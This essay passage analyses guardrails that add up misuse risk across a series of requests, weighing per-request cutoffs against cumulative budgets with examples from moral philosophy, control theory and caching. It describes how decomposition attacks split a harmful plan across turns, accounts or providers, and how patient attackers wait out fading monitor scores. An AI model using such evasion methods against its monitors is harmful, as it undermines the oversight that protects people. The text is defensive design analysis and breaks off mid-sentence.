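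A cap on the level compares R itself with the limit after each request. With a limit of 0.5 percent, it allows a request that brings R to 0.4 percent and refuses one that would bring it to 0.8 percent. R therefore stays at or below 0.5 percent, however many small steps the series contains. *The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) describes a defence of this kind, which scores the whole conversation at every turn and compares the score with a cumulative threshold.

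US clean-air rules use both sorts of limit. According to the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, one rule sets a maximum concentration for a pollutant, and another limits how far pollution in a clean area may rise above a baseline. The baseline is generally the concentration at the time of the first complete permit application that affects the area, so increases from all later factories are measured from the same starting point. If each new factory could measure its increase from the level the previous one left, the air could deteriorate indefinitely by small permitted steps, as R does under a cap on each increase.

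The cap on the level can also block harmless requests. In the five-request example, R reaches 0.0099 at the fourth request, and the guardrail refuses. If the same person then asks about the weather, R stays at 0.0099 because the question doesn't reduce the suspicion. The guardrail therefore refuses that request too, and the person in effect loses the account over a suspicion of about 1 percent.

This happens because R can rise both when a request reveals something about the person and when the answer gives that person something useful. The log-odds rule in LawZero's 2026 safety case depends only on what the answer adds, so an answer about the weather would pass whoever asked. A designer could combine the two ideas and refuse an answer only if R is over the limit and the answer would raise it further. The account's user could then still get harmless answers, but not the rest of the plan.

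Even a perfect cap on cumulative risk, R, covers only one series of requests at a time, and risk accumulates across accounts just as it does across requests. If a service has 1,000 independent accounts, each with an R of 0.4 percent, every account complies with a 0.5 percent limit, but the chance that at least one ends in harm is about 98 percent.

### Which request to charge

A guardrail that keeps a running total also needs a rule for how much of a joint harm to assign to each request. A cumulative risk budget assigns each request its step risk, the probability that it completes the harm. If all five answers are necessary, the first four requests in the example add nothing to the total and the fifth adds 0.09. Assigning the risk to the last request is useful because it counts the harm only once, and does so while the guardrail can still withhold an answer that the plan needs.

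Counting risk only when an answer completes a harm fails if the user gets the final part elsewhere. Suppose a user gets the first four parts of a harmful plan from one company's model and the fifth from another's. The first company adds nothing to the user's risk total, because none of its answers completed the harm. The second company sees a single request with no history and estimates its risk at 0.00001. The user now has the whole plan, but the two companies' totals add up to only 0.00001.

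People who misuse AI move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that it was increasingly disrupting threat actors who appeared to use several AI models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that such actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. None of this proves that anyone divided a plan to keep each company's estimate low, but it makes one company's records a poor guide to when a harm is complete.

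One remedy is to define harm to include harm completed elsewhere. If a malicious user has a 30 percent chance of finding the fifth part outside the service, the fourth answer already carries a step risk of about 0.3 × 0.0099, or 0.003. If the fifth part is in every library, the fourth answer carries the full 0.0099. Estimating the risk would then require knowing what every other source offers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service's own record can look identical whether or not someone combines the answers elsewhere.

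Another option is to charge all five requests equally, at about 0.018 each. If they all count against one account's total, this changes little, because the sum is still 0.09 and the guardrail can't detect most of it until the fifth request. It matters when the requests count against different totals. If one account sent the first four requests and another sent the last, equal charging assigns 0.073 to the first account and 0.018 to the second, whereas charging only the last request assigns everything to the second. But the provider must first discover that the accounts belong together, and by then it has already answered the earlier requests.

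Equal shares seem unfair if some parts matter more than others. The Shapley value is the usual tool for dividing a joint result by contribution. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) recounts that economists first used it to share out a surplus that several producers had earned together. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the parts could arrive. If there are five parts and all are indispensable, only the last to arrive adds anything. Each part is last in a fifth of the orders, so the shares are again equal.

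The shares differ if some parts have substitutes. Suppose a plan needs part A together with either B or C. The user can request the three parts in six orders. A completes the plan in four of them, and B and C in one each, so A bears two thirds of the charge and B and C a sixth each. With a joint risk of 0.09, that is 0.06 for A and 0.015 each for B and C. Charging the last request would give the whole 0.09 to whichever part the user asked for last.

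Legal scholars have faced the same difficulty. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, cites work by Ferey and Dehez on court cases in which the damage from each person's act depends on what others did earlier. Ferey and Dehez found that the Shapley value gives reasonable results in such cases. A series of requests has a similar structure, but courts divide a loss after it has happened, when the acts are known, whereas a guardrail must set its charge before releasing the first answer, without knowing which others will follow.

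The principle is also open to objection. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value may assign the most blame to whoever contributes most to a task, which can conflict with intuitions about responsibility. Applied to requests, the method would deduct the most from the risk budget for the part that most plans need. That part may well be common dual-use knowledge, and honest people would then lose the most budget for asking an ordinary question.

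A provider could also leave the risk undivided and charge each request the entire series risk at that moment, whatever other companies may have supplied. This is analogous to the American doctrine of joint and several liability. In an example from *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), Suzy and Billy are each responsible to degree one half for shattering something that belongs to Ned. Under the doctrine, if Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy. In the five-request example, the provider's charges add up to about 0.10, slightly more than the true 0.09, including 0.0099 at the fourth request, before the user can go elsewhere for the fifth. The method works badly for long, uneventful histories. An account whose series risk stays at 0.004 would accumulate a charge of 0.2 over 50 harmless requests, although the risk had not risen.

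## Whether to judge the single act or the series

Moral philosophers also disagree about whether to judge acts one at a time or as a series. Their dispute is about deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even if they would lead to the best result. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of killing one innocent person and using the organs to save five others, which deontologists forbid. Absolutists, the strictest deontologists, say that no amount of good could justify such an act. Kant held this view about breaking promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held it about knowingly punishing the innocent.

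An absolutist also needs a rule for acts that only might break a prohibition. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three. If any chance of breaking the prohibition makes an act wrong, nearly everything is wrong, since whatever you do today might break a promise you have forgotten. If only certainty makes it wrong, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a probability threshold, t, above which no amount of good can justify the act, though enough good can justify it below t.

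### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith argue against the threshold in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

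Suppose that t is 10 percent and that each skier independently has an 8 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the threshold, so you ought to fire it. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent. The argument has four premises:

1. An act that does enough good is permitted if its probability of breaking the prohibition is below t, and forbidden if that probability is above t.
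2. Each shot is judged alone, so each is permitted whether or not you fire the other.
3. If each of two acts is permitted whether or not you do the other, doing both is permitted.
4. Firing both shots has a probability above t of breaking the prohibition, and the threshold applies to the pair as well as to each shot.

Together they imply that firing both shots is permitted and also forbidden, so at least one premise is false.

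The words "whether or not" in the third premise come from Huemer, and the argument fails without them. In his example, Susan has to defuse a bomb. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire will defuse it, but cutting both will set it off. She may therefore cut either wire but not both. This isn't paradoxical, because cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do. The skiers are different because neither shot affects the other. In the terms of the last section, the skiers are a case of repetition and the wires are a case of composition, and only repetition produces the paradox.

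Huemer also shows that the difficulty extends beyond prohibitions. Suppose you think a great work of art is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefit to the poor, and you have $20,000 to give away. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance of producing a masterpiece slightly below the threshold t. If you judge each gift separately, the money should go to the poor, but if you judge them together, the chance of a masterpiece is above t and you should make both gifts. The same problem arises for any theory that gives one kind of reason infinite priority but applies it only above a fixed probability.

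Critics of thresholds also ask what justifies the value of t, and why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise would be acceptable but 28 percent forbidden. Tarsney answers with the example of a person who has tickets to a game but can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. If the chance that he promised is at least 50 percent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and likelier to reach some, so he has no reason to prefer the game. Below 50 percent, the game has the better chance of a good afternoon with no broken promise. Tarsney concedes that 50 percent seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. A 50 percent threshold doesn't resolve the skiers case either, since two skiers who each have a 40 percent chance of being innocent fall below it individually, but the chance that at least one is innocent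 is 64 percent.

### What one person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking whom the prohibition protects. If the prohibition rests on the objections individuals are entitled to make, each skier can object only to his own 8 percent chance of being shot while innocent, since nobody bears the combined 15 percent risk. An individualist can therefore permit both shots and reject the fourth premise, because the threshold applies to each person's risk and not to the combined risk of different people.

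This is plausible for two skiers, and it has some appeal even for many small risks to different people. Tarsney imagines a thousand acts, each with a 1 percent chance of killing a different innocent person and each certain to save ten others. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996 percent. Still, each person at risk has only a 1 percent chance of being killed, and a thousand separate agents could each have taken one of these risks without anyone objecting to the total.

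Huemer describes a case in which refusing to add risks across people leads to a terrible conclusion. Joe is a soldier who can end a just war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10 percent for each individual, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, since each resident had only a 10 percent chance of being chosen. The result is still absurd when the two risks are further apart. With a hundred cities, each resident's risk would be 1 percent, and a million people would still die.

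So the individualist has a good answer to the skier example, but keeping each person's risk at or below t can't be all that matters. A defender could add a separate limit on the number of victims, but that would require counting harm across people, which the reply was meant to avoid.

### Many risks to one person

The reply is weaker when the same person bears every risk. Suppose someone does ten things, each with an independent 5 percent chance of killing the same innocent person. Each act is below a 10 percent threshold, but together they give her about a 40 percent chance of being killed. If the prohibition rests on what she can object to, she can clearly object to the ten acts together. Individualism therefore supports adding up the risks in this case, and an individualist who refuses to do so has to explain why the risks from earlier acts no longer count toward her complaint.

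Huemer points out this gap, though he allows that it may trouble us less because repeated risks to the same people are rarer than risks spread over different people. But they aren't very rare; a factory that vents a little toxic gas every day, for example, exposes the same neighbours every time.

In other cases, many acts contribute to a single harm. If someone puts a drop of poison into a village well each day, and the water is harmless until the hundredth drop, then whether one drop is permitted depends on the others, as with Susan's wires. A rule that judges single acts but takes earlier ones into account forbids the hundredth drop to anyone who knows that the well already holds 99, because that person knows the next will kill. But a stranger who does not know about the earlier drops could add the last one without exceeding the risk threshold, given his evidence. The individualist reply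 does not apply here, because it objects to adding up the risks of different people, and every villager drinks from the same well.

### A lifetime of driving and a million trials

A defender of thresholds could instead reject the second premise, that each shot is judged alone, and apply t to the combined risk of everything the agent does. An agent who has shot one skier then may not shoot the other. This protects the person who faces ten separate risks, but it also adds together risks that seem unrelated.

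Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* mentions driving as one of several everyday risks. Suppose each trip has a one in a million chance of killing someone. A person who makes two trips a day for 50 years makes 36,500 trips, with a total risk of about 3.6 percent. If the threshold were 1 percent, she would have to stop in her fourteenth year of driving, even though her last trip was as safe as her first. A threshold of 10 percent would let her drive for all 50 years, but a bus company would soon reach it because it makes many more trips.

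Many absolutists would answer that their prohibition covers only intended killings, so careful driving doesn't count. Huemer replies that we can intend a harm and still be uncertain about whom we are harming, as when a court punishes a defendant without being sure he is guilty. He imagines a policy of punishing people only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t. With t at 10 percent, that means being more than 99.99 percent sure of guilt. But if a million convictions each carried a risk just under this limit, about a hundred innocent people would be punished. To keep the chance of even one such error below 10 percent, the risk in each conviction could be only about one in ten million, and evidence is hardly ever that good.

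We also have to decide whose acts belong to the series. If other people's acts count, each conviction by any jury raises the standard of proof for all later ones. If only the agent's own acts count, Huemer notes, one jury might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt while another needs to be 99 percent sure, because the second has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence. Even two jurors hearing the same evidence could have to apply different standards. Tarsney similarly objects that one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, only because she has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget".

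The answer for the driver also depends on when we ask. On the day she gets her licence, a lifetime of driving carries a 3.6 percent risk of killing someone. Twenty years later she knows that none of her past trips killed anyone, so the probability that she has ever killed someone is zero, and her next trip raises it to one in a million. A limit on that probability would never stop her, but a limit on the sum of all the risks she has taken eventually would. The two limits differ less for a judge, because courts often never learn whether they convicted the right person.

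### One bullet or two

Lee-Stronach generalizes the grouping problem. Suppose that each week we can run a small risk of causing a child to live in torture, for the sake of society's happiness. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but the total eventually exceeds it, so whether we may continue depends on whether we describe a year of this as 52 acts or one. He proves that no fixed limit on each act's risk can allow some risks, forbid others and always give the same verdict however we describe the conduct. The proof assumes that an act's moral features count the same whatever other acts accompany it.

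Tarsney tries to avoid the problem by applying the threshold only to single choices, a view he calls Minimalism. Whether a series of choices is permissible then depends on the choices in it. Like the individualists, he rejects the fourth premise, but for a different reason. Deontologists already refuse to trade one choice against another, since they say you shouldn't tell a lie now even to keep yourself from telling five equally bad lies later. Minimalism permits both shots at the skiers, but by the same reasoning it permits the ten 5 percent risks to one person, which makes it worse than individualism in that case.

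Minimalism also needs a way of counting choices. Jackson and Smith ask about a marksman good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that he still makes two choices, since he controls separately whether each skier dies. But if his only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to spare both, he makes one choice, with a 15 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and Minimalism forbids the shot. The marksman may therefore kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive and admits that he has no worked-out account of what counts as one choice.

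He accepts this drawback because he thinks every alternative is worse, and he argues for this in a chain of small steps. If one person may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, a thousand people may each do so. Then one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that does the same thing. Next we remove all but the master button, then link the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally learn their names. The conclusion is that it is permissible to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept.

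Tarsney thinks the least bad place to start objecting is where the separate buttons disappear. An individualist would more naturally start when the names become known, since until then each person faces only a 1 percent risk, and afterwards ten of them face certain death. But then you could keep the act permissible by choosing not to find out who will die. Anyone who judges whole series would object much earlier, when one person runs the risk a thousand times, and would have to accept the lifetime budget that Tarsney finds implausible.

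### Doing without a threshold

Some later defenders of absolutism drop the fixed threshold in the first premise. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Lee-Stronach explains that this is compatible with an absolute prohibition if value is bounded. The value of doing good then keeps rising as more people benefit, but levels off below the value of not breaking the prohibition.

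Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 100, and that the good an act does can never be worth more than 90. Then no amount of good justifies an act that is certain to kill. A 1 percent risk of killing is an expected loss of only 1, so saving ten people, worth perhaps 30, justifies it. But a thousand such risks, judged together, are an expected loss of 1,000 if every killing counts in full, and the good they do is still worth at most 90. Here too, whether the risks are permitted depends on whether we judge them one at a time or together. This may not worry Lee-Stronach, who accepts that the value of one part of our conduct can depend on the rest, but it means that limiting the value of the good doesn't settle where a series begins and ends.

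Tenenbaum (2017) argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that multiplying values by probabilities is the wrong way to extend deontology to risk, and that using thresholds is a version of the same mistake. On his view, prohibitions apply to intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person is doing. He imagines someone driving a truck of food to a famine-stricken town across farmland where the driver couldn't see any children who were playing. He thinks this is wrong during the school holidays, even for the sake of the famine victims, but may be required during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away. He agrees that the likelihood of hitting a child matters, but denies that multiplying probabilities by values gives the right answer. Lee-Stronach cites him for the idea that moral features can emerge at different levels of description, so a thousand crossings might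 be wrong as a policy even if each crossing is permissible. We would still have to decide when separate crossings amount to a policy.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight, a probability p of doing so has p times that weight. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as much as 50 other deaths. Shooting one skier then counts as much as 0.08 × 50, or 4, deaths and saves ten people. Shooting both counts as much as 8 deaths and saves 20. Shooting is still permissible with a thousand skiers, however we group the shots, because the harms and benefits grow in proportion and there is no limit on the total harm. But the same weights permit killing one person who is certainly innocent to save 51. Huemer thinks a moderate deontologist can accept such exceptions in extreme circumstances, whereas Tarsney thinks finite weights give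 up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

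## How a cumulative risk budget works and what it guarantees

A cumulative risk budget sets one limit on the total risk from a series of requests, so a guardrail may refuse a request it would have allowed an hour earlier. Tarsney found such a budget implausible as a rule for a person's lifetime. It is easier to accept for a guardrail, because an engineer can decide where the series begins and ends and because the budget provides a guarantee that a per-request cutoff does not.

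### The rule and its proof

For each request, the guardrail takes these steps:

1. It estimates the step risk r, the probability, given the history, that answering this request completes a harm.
2. It adds r to the total already charged to the session, account or service.
3. If the new total would exceed B, it refuses the request and leaves the total as it was.
4. Otherwise it answers and records the new total.

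*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar check to the steps of an AI agent. If a step would exactly use up the budget, the agent may take it but must then stop. If a step would exceed the budget, the system draws an alternative action and checks that one instead.

To see what the rule guarantees, let pₖ be the true probability, given everything on record when request k arrives, that answering it completes a harm. Let Aₖ be 1 if the guardrail answers and 0 if it refuses, and let N be the number of harms that its answers complete. If rₖ ≥ pₖ for every request, then

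E[N] = E[Σ Aₖpₖ] ≤ E[Σ Aₖrₖ] ≤ B.

The equality holds because the guardrail decides whether to answer before anyone knows if the answer will complete a harm, so each answered request adds pₖ to the expected number of harms. The next step replaces each true probability with an estimate at least as high. The last step holds because the rule keeps the sum of these estimates at or below B. The chance of at least one harm can't exceed the expected number of harms, so it is also at most B.

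The proof doesn't require the requests to be independent, because expected values add up whether or not they are. It also holds if the user chooses each request after studying the last answer, because pₖ already accounts for that answer. The designer doesn't need to know how many requests will come. In the exploding bandit game, a cutoff of 0.1 allowed a risk of up to 0.93 over 25 pulls, and the designer could correct the cutoff only by knowing the episode length. With accurate estimates, a budget of 0.1 would keep the chance of an explosion at or below 0.1 in an episode of any length.

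The condition on the estimates is stricter than being right on average. Suppose every action an agent could take has a true risk of 2 percent, and the estimator reports 0.5 or 3.5 percent with equal probability, so its average is correct. An agent that keeps drawing alternatives until one gets the lower estimate will count only 0.5 percent against the budget for each 2 percent risk, and the true total can reach four times the budget.

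Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 offers one way to meet the condition. If "harm" in the proposition means that the current request completes the harm, then with probability at least 1 − δ no estimate is ever too low, and the chance of any harm is at most B + δ. With δ at 5 percent, cutting B from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the bound only from 6 percent to 5.1 percent. A small bound therefore requires a small δ too, but reducing δ lets more alarming theories onto the guardrail's list, which raises its estimates.

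The guarantee is also an average over everyone with the same record. If one in a hundred people who ask a question will certainly use the answer to do harm, the step risk is 0.01, and a budget of 0.02 allows the question. The bound holds for the average account, even though every dangerous person who asks gets the answer and uses it to do harm.

### Adding up estimates that lack history

A running total doesn't correct the error of a guardrail that scores each request in isolation. In the five-request example, the request-only estimates sum to only 0.00005, because the estimate for the fifth request doesn't account for the first four and is far below the true step risk of 0.09. A budget low enough to catch that total would be unrealistic, because honest people would exceed it almost immediately.

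With history-aware estimates, the system refuses the fifth request under either a cumulative budget of 0.05 or a per-request cutoff of 5 percent. The refusal in this example is therefore due entirely to including the history in the estimates. Keeping a running total becomes useful only when small step risks recur.

*DreamGuard* (2026) describes the kind of estimator a budget needs. Its guardrail encodes an agent's past steps together with the proposed one, scores both the immediate hazard and the accumulated risk, and can pass, hold or block the action. Before counting these scores against a budget, a designer would have to show that they are probabilities, or at least that they are not lower than the true probabilities.

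A budget by itself also allows a single request to use the whole allowance. With B at 20 percent, one request could have a step risk of 20 percent, which few providers would accept, so a provider would probably keep a per-request cutoff as well.

### Earlier budgets in planning and control

Engineers who plan vehicle movements have used the same addition for years. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for vehicles such as small personal aircraft. A passenger might want to fly from Provincetown, Massachusetts, to Bedford within 30 minutes, with no more than a 0.001 percent chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. The 0.001 percent limit is a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any failure during the whole flight.

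The planner replaces the limit with many smaller ones, such as one for each obstacle at each moment. If the whole flight may fail with probability Δ, each smaller limit i gets an allowance δᵢ, and the allowances must satisfy

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ.

The total risk of the flight is then at most Δ by Boole's inequality, which generalizes the earlier bound np. Ono and colleagues call this method risk allocation.

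As with repeated requests, the sum overstates the risk if failures coincide. If they always happen together and the allowances are equal, a plan with 100 limits would use only a hundredth of the permitted risk. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be nearer the opposite case, in which failures never coincide and the sum equals the true risk. If failures are independent and Δ is 1 percent, they put the true risk at about 0.99 percent.

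Cumulative risk budgets also draw on constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, incurs a numerical penalty called a cost and moves to a new state. In the constrained version, the agent minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. Altman (1998) studied limits on total expected cost and showed how to compute optimal policies with linear programming.

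Ono and colleagues object that such limits control only the expected cost and can't strictly bound the probability of a violation. This matters for an aircraft's fuel use, because average use can be acceptable even if a few flights are disastrous. The objection is weaker if the "cost" is the number of harms, because an expected number of 0.01 implies that the chance of any harm is at most 1 percent.

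Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted a stronger guarantee for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They give the example of landing a plane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough. Their method tells the learning system how much of its safety budget is left. Without discounting of later costs, the remaining budget z starts at d and changes by

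zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − lₜ,

where lₜ is the safety cost of step t. If z falls below zero, the training objective adds an infinite penalty, which the researchers replace with a large finite one in practice. The system can then learn to take more care as its budget runs down, which it couldn't do if it saw only its surroundings. A policy trained with one budget can also work with others. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) builds on the method by adjusting the initial budget during training, which can reduce the number of violations while the system is still learning.

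A risk budget for a guardrail combines the two kinds of limit. The charges stay within B in every run, as the safety costs are meant to in *Sauté RL*, but the harms stay within B only on average, because the guardrail cannot ensure that a permitted request with a 1 percent risk causes no harm.

### Dividing and renewing the budget

If a designer knows that n requests will come, the simplest choice is to give each an equal share of the budget, B/n. The budget then works as a per-request cutoff. For 25 pulls of the bandit and a budget of 0.1, each pull gets 0.004, close to the exact value of 0.0042 worked out earlier. If a request uses less than its share, the rest goes unused.

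*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) shows how large this waste can be. In its simulation, a vehicle had to stay within boundaries, with a permitted failure probability of 0.03. The true probability was far below 0.03 with equal shares, but close to it when an algorithm adjusted the shares step by step.

Larger shares of the budget can also go to the decisions where taking a risk is most useful. Ono and colleagues imagine a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. A good driver passes close to the wall at the corner, where this saves time, and keeps well away from it on the straight, where going close would save none. A guardrail could similarly save some of an account's budget for its most useful requests, but the driver can see the whole track, while the user's future requests are unknown. With an ordinary running total, requests use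 the budget in the order they arrive, so trivial questions in the morning can use up the allowance for an important one in the afternoon.

The accounts on a service must also share a total budget. As calculated earlier, if 1,000 accounts each carry a 0.4 percent risk, the chance of at least one harm is 98 percent. Keeping the risk for the whole service at 0.5 percent would limit each account to a budget of 0.0005 percent.

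*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes checking several totals at once. In its example, a company has 50 AI agents that buy supplies. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a supplier raises its price, all the agents try to buy at once. Before each order, the system checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and reserves the charge in all three. Reserving the charge first prevents two agents from spending the same remaining budget at the same time.

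In 300 simulated runs, limits on individual orders let the fleet exceed the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance, at about 48% of it. When an attacker tried to move $1.5 million in many small orders, the shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the sum. A circuit breaker that stopped purchases only after losses reached the tolerance let them grow to 2.2 times that amount when its information arrived late.

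The protection meant losing a good deal of business. The budget admitted all the routine purchases before the price rise but only 14 percent of those in the rush that followed. The simulation also gave the guardrail correct purchase types and reasonable prices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler guarantee only that the declared charges stay within the budget. Actual losses may exceed those charges if the prices are wrong or a common cause makes many purchases go bad together. A budget of probabilities handles common causes better because expected numbers of harms simply add up, whereas the near-worst-case losses that the purchasing scheme charges for each order do not.

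Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also return the charge to the budget if an agent cancels an order or recovers the money. A guardrail for a chatbot could rarely do this, because a user who has read an answer keeps the information.

Most budgets would need to renew, or every long-lived account would eventually stop working. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest short periods to limit sudden bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns. But a renewing budget limits expected harm only within each period. A budget of 0.01 that renews every day permits an expected 3.65 harms a year, and a user who exhausts one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after uses 0.02 within minutes. A designer could instead halve the allowance each year, which would keep the total below twice the first year's amount. After ten years, though, the yearly allowance would be about a thousandth of the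 original.

### Scores that fade

Some monitors keep a running risk score that looks like a budget but can fall again. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, describe one for AI agents that handle loans, insurance and securities. After each message from the user, it updates a session score:

new score = max(risk of this message, γ × old score).

The factor γ is normally 0.7, so a score of 0.3 drops to 0.21 after one quiet message, below the level at which the monitor warns the agent. Jia and colleagues chose this rate so that an isolated weak signal would soon stop mattering. If the monitor detects one of three serious signs, such as a reference to an approval that doesn't exist, γ becomes 1 for the rest of the session, so the score no longer fades.

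Even without pauses, the formula differs from a budget because it takes the larger of two numbers instead of their sum. Ten messages that each score 0.2 leave the session at 0.2, while a budget would add them up to 2.0. FinHarness also adds up the scores of the agent's last five steps and sends the next decision to a stronger judge if the sum exceeds 1. This can reveal a weak but persistent signal. In one example, five steps at 0.22 each came to 1.1, and the agent then passed the case to a human. But older steps drop out of the sum, and crossing the limit leads to closer inspection rather than refusal.

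In a test with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, FinHarness reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.3 to 15.0 percent. Approval of legitimate cases fell only from 41.1 to 39.3 percent, although the unprotected agent already rejected most of them. With a strong judge that read just the last five steps, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded, which was not a statistically significant difference from FinHarness. Jia and colleagues set the scores by hand and caution that they didn't test an attacker who knew the system. The result is better evidence for looking at earlier steps than for this way of combining scores.

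*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, proves that the wait needed for a fading score to drop back below its limit doesn't grow with the length of the run, so a patient attacker loses little by waiting. The researchers' system keeps its records from one task to the next and stops the score from fading once it detects a breach of its rules. They prove a constant limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the system runs. The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through the system and that its checker has at least a fixed chance of detecting an unauthorised one.

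Letting old charges fade would weaken the guarantee even if the budget adds up every charge. Suppose a guardrail multiplies the total by 0.7 before adding each new charge, and refuses any request that would push it past B. A user could then add B with the first request and 0.3B with each later one, so the charges would reach about 31 times B over 100 requests. Such a rule limits how fast risk builds up and keeps old charges from counting against honest users indefinitely, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

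### Evidence that pooling helps

Some of the best evidence that pooling is useful in practice comes from semantic caching, which is unrelated to misuse. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions, which avoids running the model again. Sometimes the new question only looks similar, and the user gets a wrong answer. The operator therefore limits how many queries may receive wrong answers, for example to 1 percent of all queries.

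The semantic cache vCache applies the limit to each query separately. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that it made only 12 to 55 percent of the errors it was allowed on three public sets of queries. Separate limits can waste the allowance. Suppose that reusing an answer carries a 0.1 percent risk of error for 90 queries and a 3 percent risk for ten others. With a 1 percent limit on each query, the cache reuses answers for only the 90, with an expected 0.09 errors. With a pooled limit of one error per hundred queries, it can reuse answers for all 100, with an expected 0.39 errors.

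Cui and colleagues built a cache that pools the risk budget across queries and uses it on the least risky ones first. When queries came in random order, it reused 40 percent more answers than vCache. Part of the gain came from sharing evidence between similar questions, whereas vCache gathered evidence for each stored answer separately. The pooled cache stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of data and budget, while vCache exceeded it in one. But vCache reused more answers when queries came sorted by type and the limit was 1 percent, at 38.9 percent compared with 36.4 percent for the pooled cache.

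The new cache also estimates how many errors it has made. It sends a random share of the queries it could have answered from storage to the language model instead, and compares the two answers. If it checks one in ten, each error it finds represents about nine that reached users. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, whatever order the queries come in. When errors accumulate faster than the budget allows, the cache becomes stricter about reusing stored answers.

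A misuse guardrail can't easily copy this check. Wrong cached answers are common and quick to identify, but a harm may happen months after the answer, or the provider may never hear of it. The cache's budget also grows with traffic because it limits the share of wrong answers, whereas a misuse budget that limits the total number of harms stays the same however many people use the service. The study supports the claim that pooling wastes less of an allowance, but it provides no evidence that anyone can estimate misuse risk well enough to use one safely.

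### When honest users run out

Suppose an AI agent makes 50,000 calls to a software tool while it reorganises a company's files. Every call is harmless, but the guardrail can't rule out harm, so it assigns each one a risk of 0.000001. The first 10,000 calls use up a risk budget of 0.01, and the guardrail refuses the remaining 40,000. Even a per-request cutoff as low as 0.00001 would have allowed all 50,000.

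To let the agent finish, the provider could raise the budget to 0.05 or show that each call carries a risk of at most 0.0000002. Such a small risk is difficult to demonstrate, and any estimate that is too low weakens the guarantee. Adding a safety margin makes the shortage worse. If the designer multiplies every estimate by 20, roughly the average error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, the agent gets only 500 calls.

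This differs from an ordinary false positive because the guardrail may rate every call as extremely safe and still refuse the 10,001st, even though it is no more suspicious than the first. The heaviest users lose the most. Under a shared budget, someone could also deliberately use up the allowance to block everyone else, so each account would need its own limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would send a request that exceeds the budget to a person with authority to approve it. The approval would create a separate, recorded allowance rather than raise B, so the ordinary budget would still show how much risk the system took without approval. This would suit the company reorganising its files, whose administrator could approve the whole job once, better than a public chatbot, whose provider would need staff to review cases from millions of strangers.

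### Three thousand years without an incident

Now suppose a provider handles 100 billion requests a year and will tolerate 0.001 serious harms a year, or one in a thousand years. Spread evenly, that leaves each request a risk of

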